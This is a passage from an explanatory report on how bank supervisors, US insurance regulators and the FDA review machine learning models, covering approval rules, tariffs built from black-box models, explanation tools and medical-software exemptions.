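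A complex model can also distort the capital calculation in a way that comparing accuracy scores may miss. Banks often use the same records twice, first to train the model that ranks borrowers and then to measure how often borrowers in each grade default. A flexible model can learn quirks of those records. Suppose it puts 1,000 of the borrowers it was trained on in the best grade, and two of them defaulted. If six of the next 1,000 borrowers in that grade default, the bank has been holding capital for a third of the true risk. In the worst grades, the bank can instead overestimate the risk. The ECB therefore expects banks to assess and address this bias.

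If the relationship between inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the bank is expected to use explanation tools. These should show how much each input contributes across all predictions and which inputs matter most in each individual case. The explanations should be robust, accurate and useful to the person acting on them, such as a credit officer deciding whether to override a rating. The bank should document the tools' weaknesses, especially if a tool is itself a model, such as a surrogate model.

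Validation staff should also review the tools at least once a year. Regulation B, the US rule on refusal letters, has no such routine check. If credit officers override a machine learning model very often, or for poor reasons, the ECB wants the bank to treat this as a strong sign that the model may be poorly designed, and in particular too complex.

The ECB generally expects a bank's first switch from a largely traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning to count as a material change, which requires approval. A bank that wants to use a model that updates itself as new data arrive should justify the choice, monitor how the model changes, and prevent it from automatically making any change that needs approval or advance notice. The bank should also check whether a series of small updates adds up to a material change. These conditions are much easier to meet with a locked model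 that has occasional new versions.

The guide creates no legal obligations. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (Elderson, 2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board writes that departing from a guide should not in itself trigger a supervisory reaction. But the bank still needs the ECB's permission, and the guide explains how the ECB intends to judge the application.

### What banks built

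*Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) is the best available survey. It reports the results of a November 2021 industry consultation by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for EU banking law. Most banks used forms of regression to set capital for credit risk, and only a few used random forests, which combine many decision trees, or other machine learning methods. The consultation drew 14 responses. Eight came from associations, so the responses represent more than 14 banks, but some described plans rather than models in use. The EBA did not count how many approved models used machine learning.

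Other sources also suggest that machine learning is rare in banks' capital models. The French banking federation said in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that its members did not use sophisticated machine learning in these models. One member was considering a random forest to predict which borrowers in default would recover, because simpler methods had performed poorly. Hurlin and Pérignon's *Machine Learning and IRB Capital Requirements* describes machine learning as rare in regulatory models. In the UK, Grant Thornton's *Fewer rules, higher expectations* reports that 6% of surveyed firms used it, although the question seems to have covered only portfolios with few defaults.

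French banks said they avoided machine learning because it was hard to interpret and implement, and because they did not know whether regulators would accept it. Respondents to the EBA also mentioned overfitting, a shortage of skilled staff and unclear rules on model changes. The European savings banks' association (ESBG) warned in its *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* that supervisors might need more time to review such models. Data were also a problem, because banks must base their estimates of default rates on long-run averages and new sources of data may not go back far enough. This matters less when a bank only needs to rank borrowers, and most of the machine learning was used for ranking.

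Respondents that used or planned to use machine learning relied heavily on post-hoc explanations. The EBA reports that 40% of respondents named Shapley values, 28% better reporting and documentation, and 20% graphical tools. As there were 14 respondents, these percentages are probably shares of answers rather than of organisations.

Banks were more willing to use complex models during development. Some used random forests or boosted trees to choose the variables for a simpler model, and others built a complex "challenger" to test the model they intended to use. An industry paper, *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, describes a neural network that served as a challenger to a new model for unsecured retail loans. It also describes a machine learning component within the rating process itself, which assesses the text of large companies' annual reports. The EBA allows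 a challenger to retrain itself freely as long as the model that sets the bank's capital stays the same. A black box used to choose variables or as a challenger helps people design or check a simpler model without setting capital itself. A frontier model would have a similar role under the proposal to deploy only inspectable artifacts.

### Guidance or the power to refuse

The ECB's guidance on machine learning appeared more than three years after the consultation, so it cannot explain why banks preferred regression in the EBA's survey. The ECB (2025) says it added the section partly because the industry had asked for clarification. If uncertainty about approval was holding banks back, the guidance may encourage them to use more machine learning, since they now know what an application should contain. The survey is too old to show whether this has happened.

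The approval requirement helps explain why banks used machine learning less for calculating capital requirements than for lending decisions. The European Banking Authority found that banks used it to detect fraud and money laundering and, within credit risk, mainly to decide whom to lend to. Many of the borrowers and much of the data would have been the same for capital models. The lack of long-run data probably accounts for part of the difference, but banks also cited doubts about regulatory acceptance. A bank can't use a capital model without approval, so it loses the money it spent building one if the supervisor rejects it.

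This comparison may understate the effect of approval, because the law does not let banks keep capital models entirely separate from lending. A bank's internal ratings must play an essential role in its credit approvals and risk management, so that it cannot show supervisors one set of ratings and run its business on another. Caution about capital models may therefore have made banks more cautious about their lending models too.

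The US evidence is weaker. FinRegLab found a preference for smaller models among banks, as one would expect if the SR 11-7 guidance had worked, since it applied only to them. But banks also had examiners who could act against unsafe practices, so SR 11-7 was never just advice to them. The preference could come from the guidance or the examiners, or banks may simply be more cautious.

Banks may also give more weight to advice from the authority that approves their models. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) suggests that the ECB's publications may in practice have worked as an extra layer of "quasi-rules". The paper still advises banks to keep evidence for any departure from them. Overall, the power to refuse a model seems to have influenced banks' choices, but there is little sign that guidance alone would have.

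### The cost of prior approval

Approving models takes up a lot of supervisors' time. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and banks' requests for new models or material changes triggered more than 90% of them (ECB, 2026). According to the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), such requests left supervisors with less capacity to investigate problems they had spotted themselves. The requests also delayed improvements to models, and some banks had to maintain an old and a new model in parallel while they waited for approval.

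Since 1 October 2026 the ECB has let banks introduce most material changes to credit risk models soon after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control function must first confirm that the model complies with the rules. Until the ECB has investigated the new model on site, the model's risk weights cannot fall below 98% of the current model's. In the mortgage example, this floor limits the initial reduction in the bank's minimum capital to about €60,000, instead of about €1.1 million. The bank can therefore start using a better model quickly while gaining little if the model is overoptimistic. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still make the bank wait for an investigation.

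The EBA's draft standards, which need the European Commission's endorsement, would also reduce the number of changes that require approval. Many would need it only if they lowered the bank's risk-weighted exposures by more than a set percentage. Fundamental redesigns would still need approval, whatever their effect on capital. The EBA distinguishes simple linear models, simple nonlinear models and complex models such as random forests and neural networks, and treats any switch between these classes as fundamental. One of its reasons is that a more complex model is harder to interpret, explain and challenge. But a bank that wanted to replace a neural network with a regression would also need approval.

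## Insurance: filing the pricing model with the regulator

US insurers generally have to show a state regulator how they calculate premiums, although *U.S. Rate Filings 101*, a primer from the software company Guidewire, notes some exceptions. For motor and home cover, an insurer usually files a tariff, a set of tables and rules from which a reader can work out the price for any customer. A filed tariff is therefore an inspectable artifact in everyday commercial use. Actuaries, who estimate insurers' risks, have worked out how to build a tariff from a black-box model and then use only the tariff. This is close to the proposal to have a frontier model write a tool and then deploy the tool instead of the model.

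### When the regulator looks

State laws typically prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Inadequate rates matter because an insurer that charges too little may be unable to pay claims. Unfair discrimination here means charging different prices to customers who present the same risk. Many states also ban insurers from using particular characteristics to set prices.

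States differ in when the regulator checks. Some require prior approval, as the ECB does for capital models. Under "file and use", an insurer can start charging the new rates once it has filed them, and the regulator can object afterwards. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, also lists "use and file", where the insurer files after it starts charging the rates, and "flex rating", where it generally needs approval only for changes above a set size. Some states require no filing for certain products.

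A Nevada regulator argued that states have essentially the same authority over unfair rates under all these systems, according to NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025). But because the timing differs, a slow review hurts the insurer under prior approval and its customers under file-and-use.

Insurers submit most filings through SERFF, the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing. A filing contains the rates, the rules for applying them and the evidence behind them. Reviewers send questions, called objections, and the insurer answers or changes the filing. Parts of a filing may become public, but the rules vary by state, and many states protect models as trade secrets. A model that the regulator can read line by line may therefore still be a black box, in Rudin's sense, to policyholders.

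### A tariff that a reviewer can check

Most of these tariffs come from a generalized linear model (GLM), in which each factor has a visible, separate effect. A common version predicts the number of claims, y, that a customer will make:

ln E[y] = ln t + β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ.

Here t is the share of the year for which the customer has cover, each x is 1 if a fact applies to the customer and 0 if it does not, and each β is a coefficient estimated from past claims. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

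E[y] = t × exp(β₀) × exp(β₁x₁) × … × exp(βₚxₚ).

Each fact therefore multiplies the expected number of claims by a fixed factor. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) gives the coefficients of a GLM for about 184,000 Norwegian motor policies. The table below turns them into a tariff.

| Fact about the policy | Coefficient | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: older man, no distance limit, medium-to-high-risk region | −2.40 | 0.091 claims a year |
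| Woman | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| Young driver | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Distance limit of 8,000 km | −0.76 | 0.47 |
| Distance limit of 12,000 km | −0.62 | 0.54 |
| Distance limit of 16,000 km | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| Distance limit of 20,000 km | −0.33 | 0.72 |
| Distance limit of 30,000 km | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| Low-risk region | −0.17 | 0.84 |
| Medium-to-low-risk region | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Highest-risk region | 0.23 | 1.26 |
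| Limit of 16,000 km or less in the highest-risk region, or no limit in a low or medium-to-low one | −0.08 | 0.92 |

For a young man in a low-risk region with a limit of 8,000 km, the tariff gives 0.091 × 1.09 × 0.47 × 0.84, or about 0.039 claims a year. If the average claim costs $5,000, his expected cost is about $195 a year. The insurer then adds expenses and profit. If he has no limit and lives in the highest-risk region, the expected cost is about $625. Insurers usually fit a second model for the size of claims, so the $5,000 also varies between customers.

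A reviewer can see that the factor rises steadily with the distance limit, as expected, and that women pay 72% more than men. An EU insurer could not use the line for sex, because pricing by sex has been prohibited there since 2012. The last line, which corrects for certain combinations of distance and region, is harder to justify intuitively, so the reviewer might ask for evidence. She can also list every price, because there are only 96 kinds of customer.

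### What reviewers ask about a model

The NAIC's white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, which its members adopted in 2021, advises state reviewers of models like this one to check whether each variable relates to expected losses, where the data came from and how the model fits into the rest of the tariff. It also advises them to find out whose premiums would change most and whether anyone could explain the change to those customers. The white paper is guidance and does not change state law.

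In November 2025 an NAIC task force adopted a Model Review Manual for the association's reviewers, who examine models at the request of state regulators. Under the checklists staff revised for the manual, an insurer with a GLM supplies every coefficient in a spreadsheet, evidence that each variable is statistically significant, and tests on data it did not use to fit the model. It also shows the full calculation for ten sample customers, from their details to the final result.

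Insurers may file factors that differ from the model's, but they must highlight any difference above 10% in the spreadsheet. If an insurer filed a factor of 1.45 for the highest-risk region in the Norwegian tariff instead of the model's 1.26, the reviewer would see the gap and could ask for a reason.

The insurer also has to explain why each variable would plausibly affect risk. This goes further than US credit law. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), an industry body, asked the NAIC to reconsider, arguing that insurers choose variables because they correlate with losses, and that asking for a rational explanation makes the analysis subjective. NAIC staff disagreed and kept the requirement.

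The checklist for tree-based models, such as gradient boosting, relies much more on post-hoc explanations. The insurer describes the model's settings, ranks the variables by importance, plots each variable's relationship to the prediction and explains why the pattern is reasonable. It also supplies a diagram of the first tree. Diagrams or rules for all the trees, which would let an auditor reproduce a prediction, appear only on a list of items that reviewers sometimes need. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, doubted that reviewers would learn anything from hundreds or thousands of trees. This is a fair point, and it also gives reason to doubt that a reviewer who receives all the trees has inspected the model.

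### Which models insurers filed

GLMs have remained the standard. According to the NAIC (2025), they make up most of the predictive models in personal motor and home tariffs. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) finds that they are still widely used even though black-box models predict better, and *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) uses a GLM as the baseline for testing neural networks.

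Regulators have nevertheless approved some filings that involve machine learning. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Machine learning methods getting approval in P&C rate filings* (2022) searched US filings from 2019 to 2021 for three terms. It found 15 mentions of "XGBoost", a program for gradient boosting, and three of "K-nearest neighbors", a method that classifies a new case by its resemblance to old ones. The count for "random forest" was between those two, so the three terms had at most 33 mentions in total.

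These counts are rough because some insurers may have used other terms or filed confidentially, and some mentions were of models that did not set prices. For example, a start-up called Just Auto described a data partner's random forest that detected when drivers were handling their phones.

Regulators asked insurers to explain these models. Nevada asked American Family which variables mattered most in its random forest, and Montana asked XL Specialty for plots of Shapley values. GEICO, one of the largest motor insurers, had a forest of 800 trees. Illinois asked whether GEICO could reproduce the forest's results by fitting a GLM to its predictions, so that GEICO would not have to submit every tree.

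Later surveys suggest wider use. In an NAIC survey of 194 home insurers, 35% said they used AI for rating, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC survey* reported that only a minority of 193 motor insurers used AI or machine learning for rating, underwriting or loss prevention. The home and motor surveys apparently did not count GLMs as AI, since NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) contrasts them with a health survey that did. But an insurer could answer yes if machine learning supplied just one input to an ordinary tariff, so 35% probably overstates the share that price directly with a black box.

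Filing a boosted model was still unusual in 2026. Ellingsworth's *Bringing Innovation to Pricing for Changing Vehicle Features and Volatile Values at Risk* describes a seminar talk that March about a model that scores the features fitted to a car. CARFAX, a vehicle data company, developed it with the consulting firm Pinnacle. The supporting documents ran to about 500 pages, compared with 70 for older GLMs. A CARFAX director said that filing such a model was new and the company was overcoming scepticism. He added that regulators had wanted GLMs explained in the same way 20 or 30 years earlier.

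Generalized linear models (GLMs) once seemed complicated. Insurers used to set rating factors one variable at a time, and the NAIC's white paper still describes GLM output as harder to interpret than that of the older method. Regulators' idea of an interpretable model has therefore changed as they learned new methods, and it may change again.

Filing rules only partly explain why insurers stayed with GLMs. Home insurers with no plans for AI mainly said they saw no compelling business case, were waiting for regulatory guidance, or lacked resources and expertise.

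### Building a tariff from a black box

Henckaerts and colleagues designed maidrr, a procedure for insurers that want both accurate predictions and a tariff they can file. It converts what any black-box claims model has learned into a GLM. In their tests, the black box was a gradient boosting model.

The first step is to measure the average effect of each variable. To find the effect of being 20 years old, the program sets every policyholder's age to 20, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, runs the black box on all the records and averages the predictions. It then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. For a variable j with value v, this average is

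f̄ⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other facts about policyholder i),

where f is the black box and n is the number of policyholders. Statisticians call the result a partial dependence effect.

The second step is to group values with similar effects, so that each group can become one line of the tariff. With more groups, the tariff follows the black box more closely but becomes longer. For each variable, the program chooses the number of groups k that minimises

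Σ w(v) × [f̄(v) − average of f̄ in v's group]² + λ log₁₀ k.

The sum measures how much detail the grouping loses, and w(v) is the share of policyholders with value v. The second term penalizes extra groups, and the penalty grows with λ.

Suppose four age bands are equally common, and the black box predicts an average of 20, 14, 10 and 10 claims per 100 drivers, from youngest to oldest. The best way to form two groups is to keep the youngest band separate and merge the other three. The table gives the loss of detail and the total for three values of λ.

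| Groups | Loss of detail | Total, λ = 10 | Total, λ = 20 | Total, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.75 | 16.75 | 16.75 | 16.75 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 5.68 | 8.69 | 32.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.77 | 9.54 | 47.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.02 | 12.04 | 60.21 |

With λ = 20, a single group would total 16.75 and two groups 8.69, so the program merges the three older bands and the tariff has two lines for age. With λ = 10, it keeps three groups. With λ = 100, any split raises the total, so all ages share one group and age drops out of the tariff. The program tries many values of λ and keeps the one whose GLM best predicts claims in held-out parts of the data.

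The program can group ages only with neighbouring ages, but it can group regions and car makes freely because they have no natural order. In the Norwegian data, it reduced 41 car makes to 11 groups.

The third step accounts for interactions between variables, which averaging one variable at a time can hide. The program measures how strongly each pair of variables interacts in the black box and sets aside the weaker pairs. For each remaining pair, it calculates the average prediction for every combination of values, subtracts the two variables' separate effects and groups what is left. The last line of the Norwegian tariff is a correction of this kind.

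Finally, the program fits a GLM to the actual claims, using the groups and combinations it has found. The insurer can then price with the GLM alone, whereas a lender uses a proxy model only to explain a black box that it keeps using. If the GLM's predictions differ from the trees', the price may be less accurate, but the filed table still shows exactly how the insurer calculated it.

### What the simpler model loses

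Henckaerts and colleagues tested maidrr on six public datasets of motor insurance policies. They measured accuracy by deviance, which is zero for perfect predictions and grows as predictions get worse. The last column shows how much higher the GLM's deviance was than the boosted trees'.

| Data set | Policyholders | Trees in the black box | Increase in deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 67,856 | 474 | 0.10% |
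| Belgium | 163,210 | 3,214 | 0.49% |
| France (freMPL) | 137,254 | 1,377 | 1.80% |
| France (freMTPL) | 677,925 | 3,216 | 0.92% |
| Norway | 183,999 | 793 | 0.03% |
| France (pricingame) | 99,859 | 1,198 | 0.48% |

The average increase was 0.64%, compared with 4.79% for a linear model fitted directly to the trees' predictions and 1.97% for a single small decision tree. The two smallest losses were in Norway and Australia, where the data had only four and five variables. Henckaerts and colleagues do not describe a final test on policies not used to build the models, so the loss on new customers could be different.

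Predictions for individuals can also differ widely even when the average loss is small. For an invented high-risk Belgian driver, the trees predicted 0.28 claims a year and the GLM 0.39, so the GLM would raise the expected cost by more than a third. A customer would notice that difference, though we can't tell from one invented driver which prediction is better.

Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2025) ran a stricter test in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*. Their black box combined boosted trees with a neural network that adjusts the trees' predictions. They derived a surrogate GLM from it and compared the surrogate with an ordinary GLM, built without the black box, on policies they had not used to build either model.

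| Data set | Terms, ordinary GLM | Terms, surrogate GLM | Deviance, ordinary GLM | Deviance, surrogate GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2 | 4 | 0.3817 | 0.3805 |
| Belgium | 7 | 9 | 0.5314 | 0.5308 |
| France | 6 | 17 | 0.2761 | 0.2738 |

The surrogate did better on all three, by 0.1% to 0.8%, but only the French improvement was statistically significant. On a fourth data set, from Norway, the ordinary GLM performed about as well as the best black boxes, and Holvoet and colleagues considered it sufficient. A black box therefore seems to help design a better tariff for some portfolios but add very little for others.

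The French improvement also made the tariff harder to read. Nine of the surrogate's 17 terms combine two variables, and five of those nine involve the customer's region. To find out how moving house would change a premium, a reviewer would have to know the driver's age, claims record and car, and the area's population density. She could still calculate every price exactly, but she could no longer read the effect of region from one line.

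The surrogate also lost some of the black box's accuracy. For a high-risk French driver, the black box predicted 0.519 claims a year and the surrogate only 0.361. Their predictions differed little for a low-risk driver or a medium-risk one.

Inspection still has clear benefits here. The Belgian surrogate included the policyholder's sex, which the ordinary GLM had left out. An insurer could see that variable in the list of terms and remove it before using the tariff.

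### Evidence from practice

It is hard to tell how many insurers file tariffs built this way. Both studies used public data, and neither reports that an insurer adopted the result. The insurer Ageas helped fund the first study through a research chair, which suggests commercial interest but not use.

The closest example in the S&P Global review is Root, a motor insurer that used a random forest to develop rating factors from details such as the ages of the driver and the car. The review does not make clear whether the forest was used only to design the factors or also to price each customer. Illinois's question to GEICO shows that at least one regulator saw a GLM as a possible substitute for examining a random forest, but S&P Global does not report GEICO's answer.

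The NAIC's checklist for tree models describes another arrangement, in which the trees sort customers into tiers and the insurer then works out a factor for each tier. The table of tiers is easy to read, but the insurer still needs the black-box trees to place each new customer. Banks that used black boxes to choose variables for simpler models are still the better-documented parallel.

### Opaque inputs

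A readable tariff may depend on inputs that nobody at the insurer can explain. If the tariff multiplies the premium by 1.3 for customers with a vendor's score of 7, the reviewer can check the multiplication but not how the customer got a 7. CARFAX's boosted model produces such a score, so its supporting documents matter even if an insurer puts the score into an ordinary GLM. The NAIC also has questions about neural networks that analyse photographs of homes, such as who labelled the training images and in what season the photographs were taken.

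Missing data cause a more basic problem. A Pennsylvania regulator told the NAIC task force about a filing in which a vendor could not supply a score for 45% of policies. Insurers often put such customers in an "unknown" category with its own factor. The regulator said some customers ended up there because a name was misspelled or the vendor's system was down when the insurer sent its query. In another filing, the rate for an unknown territory was more than 1,000% higher than for a known one. Pennsylvania raised this three times before the insurer removed it.

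The regulator could find these problems because "unknown" appeared as a line with a number beside it. Checking the scores themselves requires access to the vendor. In December 2025, Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* reported that an NAIC working group had published a draft framework for regulating vendors of data and models.

The same problem would arise if a frontier model wrote a short formula that relied on another black box to produce a risk score for each customer. Reviewers would then have to inspect the source of the score too, or rule out such inputs.

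### Too many variables and too few reviewers

In *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*, NAIC reviewers Perez and Kloese (2026) showed how easily a meaningless variable can get into a GLM. They invented a million insurance records and added 100 random variables unrelated to claims. They kept the three that looked most significant and gave them made-up meanings, such as whether the customer had recently bought Coldplay tickets or attended an actuarial seminar. Those two passed every statistical test in the sample filing. If each of 100 random variables has a 5% chance of passing a test, about five should pass by luck.

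The tariff would have charged more to Coldplay fans and to everyone whose ticket purchases were unknown. The stated reason was that Coldplay fans make poor decisions. A reviewer who reads the list of variables can reject the tariff at once, even though the statistics look sound. The example supports the NAIC's position, to which NAMIC objected, that each variable needs a rational explanation. It also shows the limits of that requirement, since an insurer can invent an explanation for almost anything.

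Real filings are harder to check than the sample, which had 40 pages. Perez and Kloese note that actual filings can run to thousands. They asked four AI systems to find 30 problems in the sample, and the best system found 14, even after they made their questions more specific. Developers have since released stronger models, so this result is weak evidence of what AI can do now. Perez and Kloese already considered AI useful for summarising filings and extracting data if experts checked the results. NAMIC reported in August 2026 that the task force's training sessions covered the use of AI to review GLMs.

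Many state insurance departments have no actuary on staff, or little money to hire one, according to the NAIC. Some must respond to a filing within a fixed period, often 30 days. The NAIC's reviewers can help, but the draft of their manual limited them mainly to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states, and allowed each state only two new model reviews a month. The reviewers leave it to the states to decide whether to accept a model, and to test whether it has a disparate impact or whether its variables correlate with unlawful characteristics.

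States can save some of this effort by sharing reviews. NAIC reports go into a confidential database that regulators can read if their state has signed an agreement with the association, so one careful review of a fixed model can serve many states. Sharing saves less effort when an insurer files different versions in different states, because someone has to compare them. The draft manual said that NAIC staff would do so only if they had time within 30 days of the request.

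## Medical software: explanation as a way out of review

State insurance regulators and the ECB review pricing and capital models even if anyone can read them, but US law lets some developers of medical software avoid review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The developer can then sell it without authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the software doesn't meet the conditions, the developer usually has to convince the FDA that it is safe and effective, but doesn't have to explain how the model reaches its answers.

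### The four conditions

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, illustrates the conditions with dozens of hypothetical products. The FDA classifies two almost identical ones differently. It considers software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient exempt, but it considers software that ranks approved treatments for a patient with depression a device. Both products search a database of clinical studies using the diagnosis and demographic details in the patient's record.

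| Condition | Chemotherapy list | Depression list |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Met: uses facts from the record | Met: uses facts from the record |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Met: the record and clinical studies | Met: the record and clinical studies |
| Supports a health professional with recommendations | Met: the clinician chooses from the list | Met: the clinician chooses from the list |
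| Lets the professional review the basis, so that she does not rely primarily on the software | Met: supplies the full studies and shows which fit the patient best | Not met: does neither |

The ban on images and signals applies to the software's inputs, so software cannot avoid it by providing an explanation. A program that reads a mammogram is a device, while one that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern. The FDA also treats five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, so a program that checks them for an irregular rhythm is a device, even if the calculation is simple enough for a nurse to do on paper.

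The software must also advise a professional and leave the decision to them. An app that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients is a device because patients use it themselves. A program that raises an alarm when it detects signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device.

The two lists differ only in what the clinician can check. The developer of the chemotherapy list explains how it selected the studies, supplies the full reports and summarises each study's strength. The software shows the basis of the ranking, the studies that most closely match the patient, and the warnings on the drugs' labels. An oncologist who doubts the top recommendation can open the study behind it and see whether the participants resembled her patient. A doctor using the depression list knows which facts the software took from the record, but she doesn't have the full reports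 and can't tell which studies match her patient.

A clinician also needs time to review the basis of a recommendation, and the FDA does not accept that she can do this in an emergency. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. One of its examples is a program that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient and indicates whether to start a particular drug. The program counts as a medical device, and would even if the algorithm were a four-line points table.

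### Whether the exemption favours interpretable models

The FDA asks developers for a plain-language account of how they built and tested the algorithm, but not for the model itself. Developers should describe the general approach (which can be machine learning), the data they used and the validation results, so that a clinician can judge whether the software suits her patients. This account resembles the documentation that Selbst and Barocas recommend.

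Another of the FDA's failing examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails because they do not adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of the data or whether the test data were independent of the training data, and because clinicians cannot see which variables most influenced a recommendation. The developers could fix all of this while keeping the same black-box model. They might compute Shapley values to identify the key variables, and the FDA does not ask them to show that such an explanation is faithful to the model. But it does suggest that clinicians should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, which is easier when the model is a short list of rules.

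The Act's wording also helps developers, because software qualifies if it is intended to enable review. Developers do not have to prove that clinicians understand it or ever open the studies. The FDA adds only that they may sometimes need to test this with users.

Developers still found the condition hard to meet. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), an article on an FDA law blog, describes the disclosures in the previous guidance (2022) as "virtually impossible to meet". Developers also could not tell how to disclose enough without giving away proprietary information. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the Act.

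The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. Under the old version, software did not qualify for the exemption from device rules if it gave a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. The FDA now says it will not enforce those rules against software that gives one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a program that predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the program if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

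Software covered by this promise is still legally a device, so the FDA could withdraw the promise without action by Congress. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the Act in other ways. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency did not ask for public comments first, which they consider unusual for changes this large.

The exemption's effect on the software that developers build is hard to measure. Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify and need not notify the FDA, so no official list of exempt products exists to compare with the regulated ones. A wrong claim to the exemption may also go unnoticed until someone complains. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) stresses that Congress removed the FDA's jurisdiction over such software. The government can bring a product back under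 regulation if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but it must first give notice and allow time for comments.

### Authorizing a black box on its performance

Software that analyses images has to go through FDA review. By July 2025 the FDA's public list of authorized AI devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen wrote in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Science, 2021) that a substantial proportion of the AI devices authorized by then used black boxes such as deep neural networks.

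Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The developer names a similar product already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology is different, the developer must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new product is at least as safe and effective. For example, a company with a neural network that flags possible bleeding in brain scans could test it on several hundred scans labelled by specialists, and show that it finds as many bleeds as the predicate with no more false alarms. The company would not have to explain which features of a scan the network responds to.

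The predicate does not have to use AI. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced these comparisons back and found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices descended from a product without AI. A comparison with such a product may reveal little about problems specific to learned models, such as poor performance on scanners missing from the training data.

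If no suitable predicate exists, the developer of a low- or moderate-risk device can apply for "De Novo" classification. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires more evidence. IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, took the De Novo route in 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and compared the program's results with those of expert graders. The program detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, against targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance.

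If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a program with this accuracy would miss about 26 of them and wrongly refer about 74 healthy people. The FDA can decide whether that is acceptable for a screening test, but a doctor can't tell from these figures whether the program is wrong about a particular patient.

Such a trial is evidence only about the version the researchers tested. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI software it had authorized typically used locked models. A significant change generally required a new submission, so a developer might put off an improvement to avoid the paperwork.

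In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the developer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without another submission. The company with the brain-scan software might plan to retrain its network on images from new scanners, and to release a version only if it finds at least 95% of bleeds in scans it wasn't trained on. Retraining the network to detect tumours would fall outside the plan. The ECB's 98% floor limits what a bank can gain from a bad change, whereas the FDA agrees in advance on the changes and the tests they must pass.

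*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), a study in npj Digital Medicine, scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on how much they disclosed about the model, its data and its performance. The average was 3.3 points out of 17. Nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. The FDA may have received much more than the companies published, and the products' instructions may contain further details. Even so, the public record for many authorized devices lacks the descriptions of data and validation that developers of exempt software are expected to give every clinician who uses it.

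### Devices built on language models

In September 2026 MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA (2026) had published a discussion paper on 18 August asking for views on how to regulate such devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency had not set out a comprehensive approach before.

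Generative AI is difficult to test the way developers test image software. A bleeding detector has one task, and specialists can label the right answers in advance. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) points out that generative systems accept open-ended requests, perform several tasks and may respond differently to similar inputs. A fixed set of test cases therefore cannot cover everything a clinician might type.

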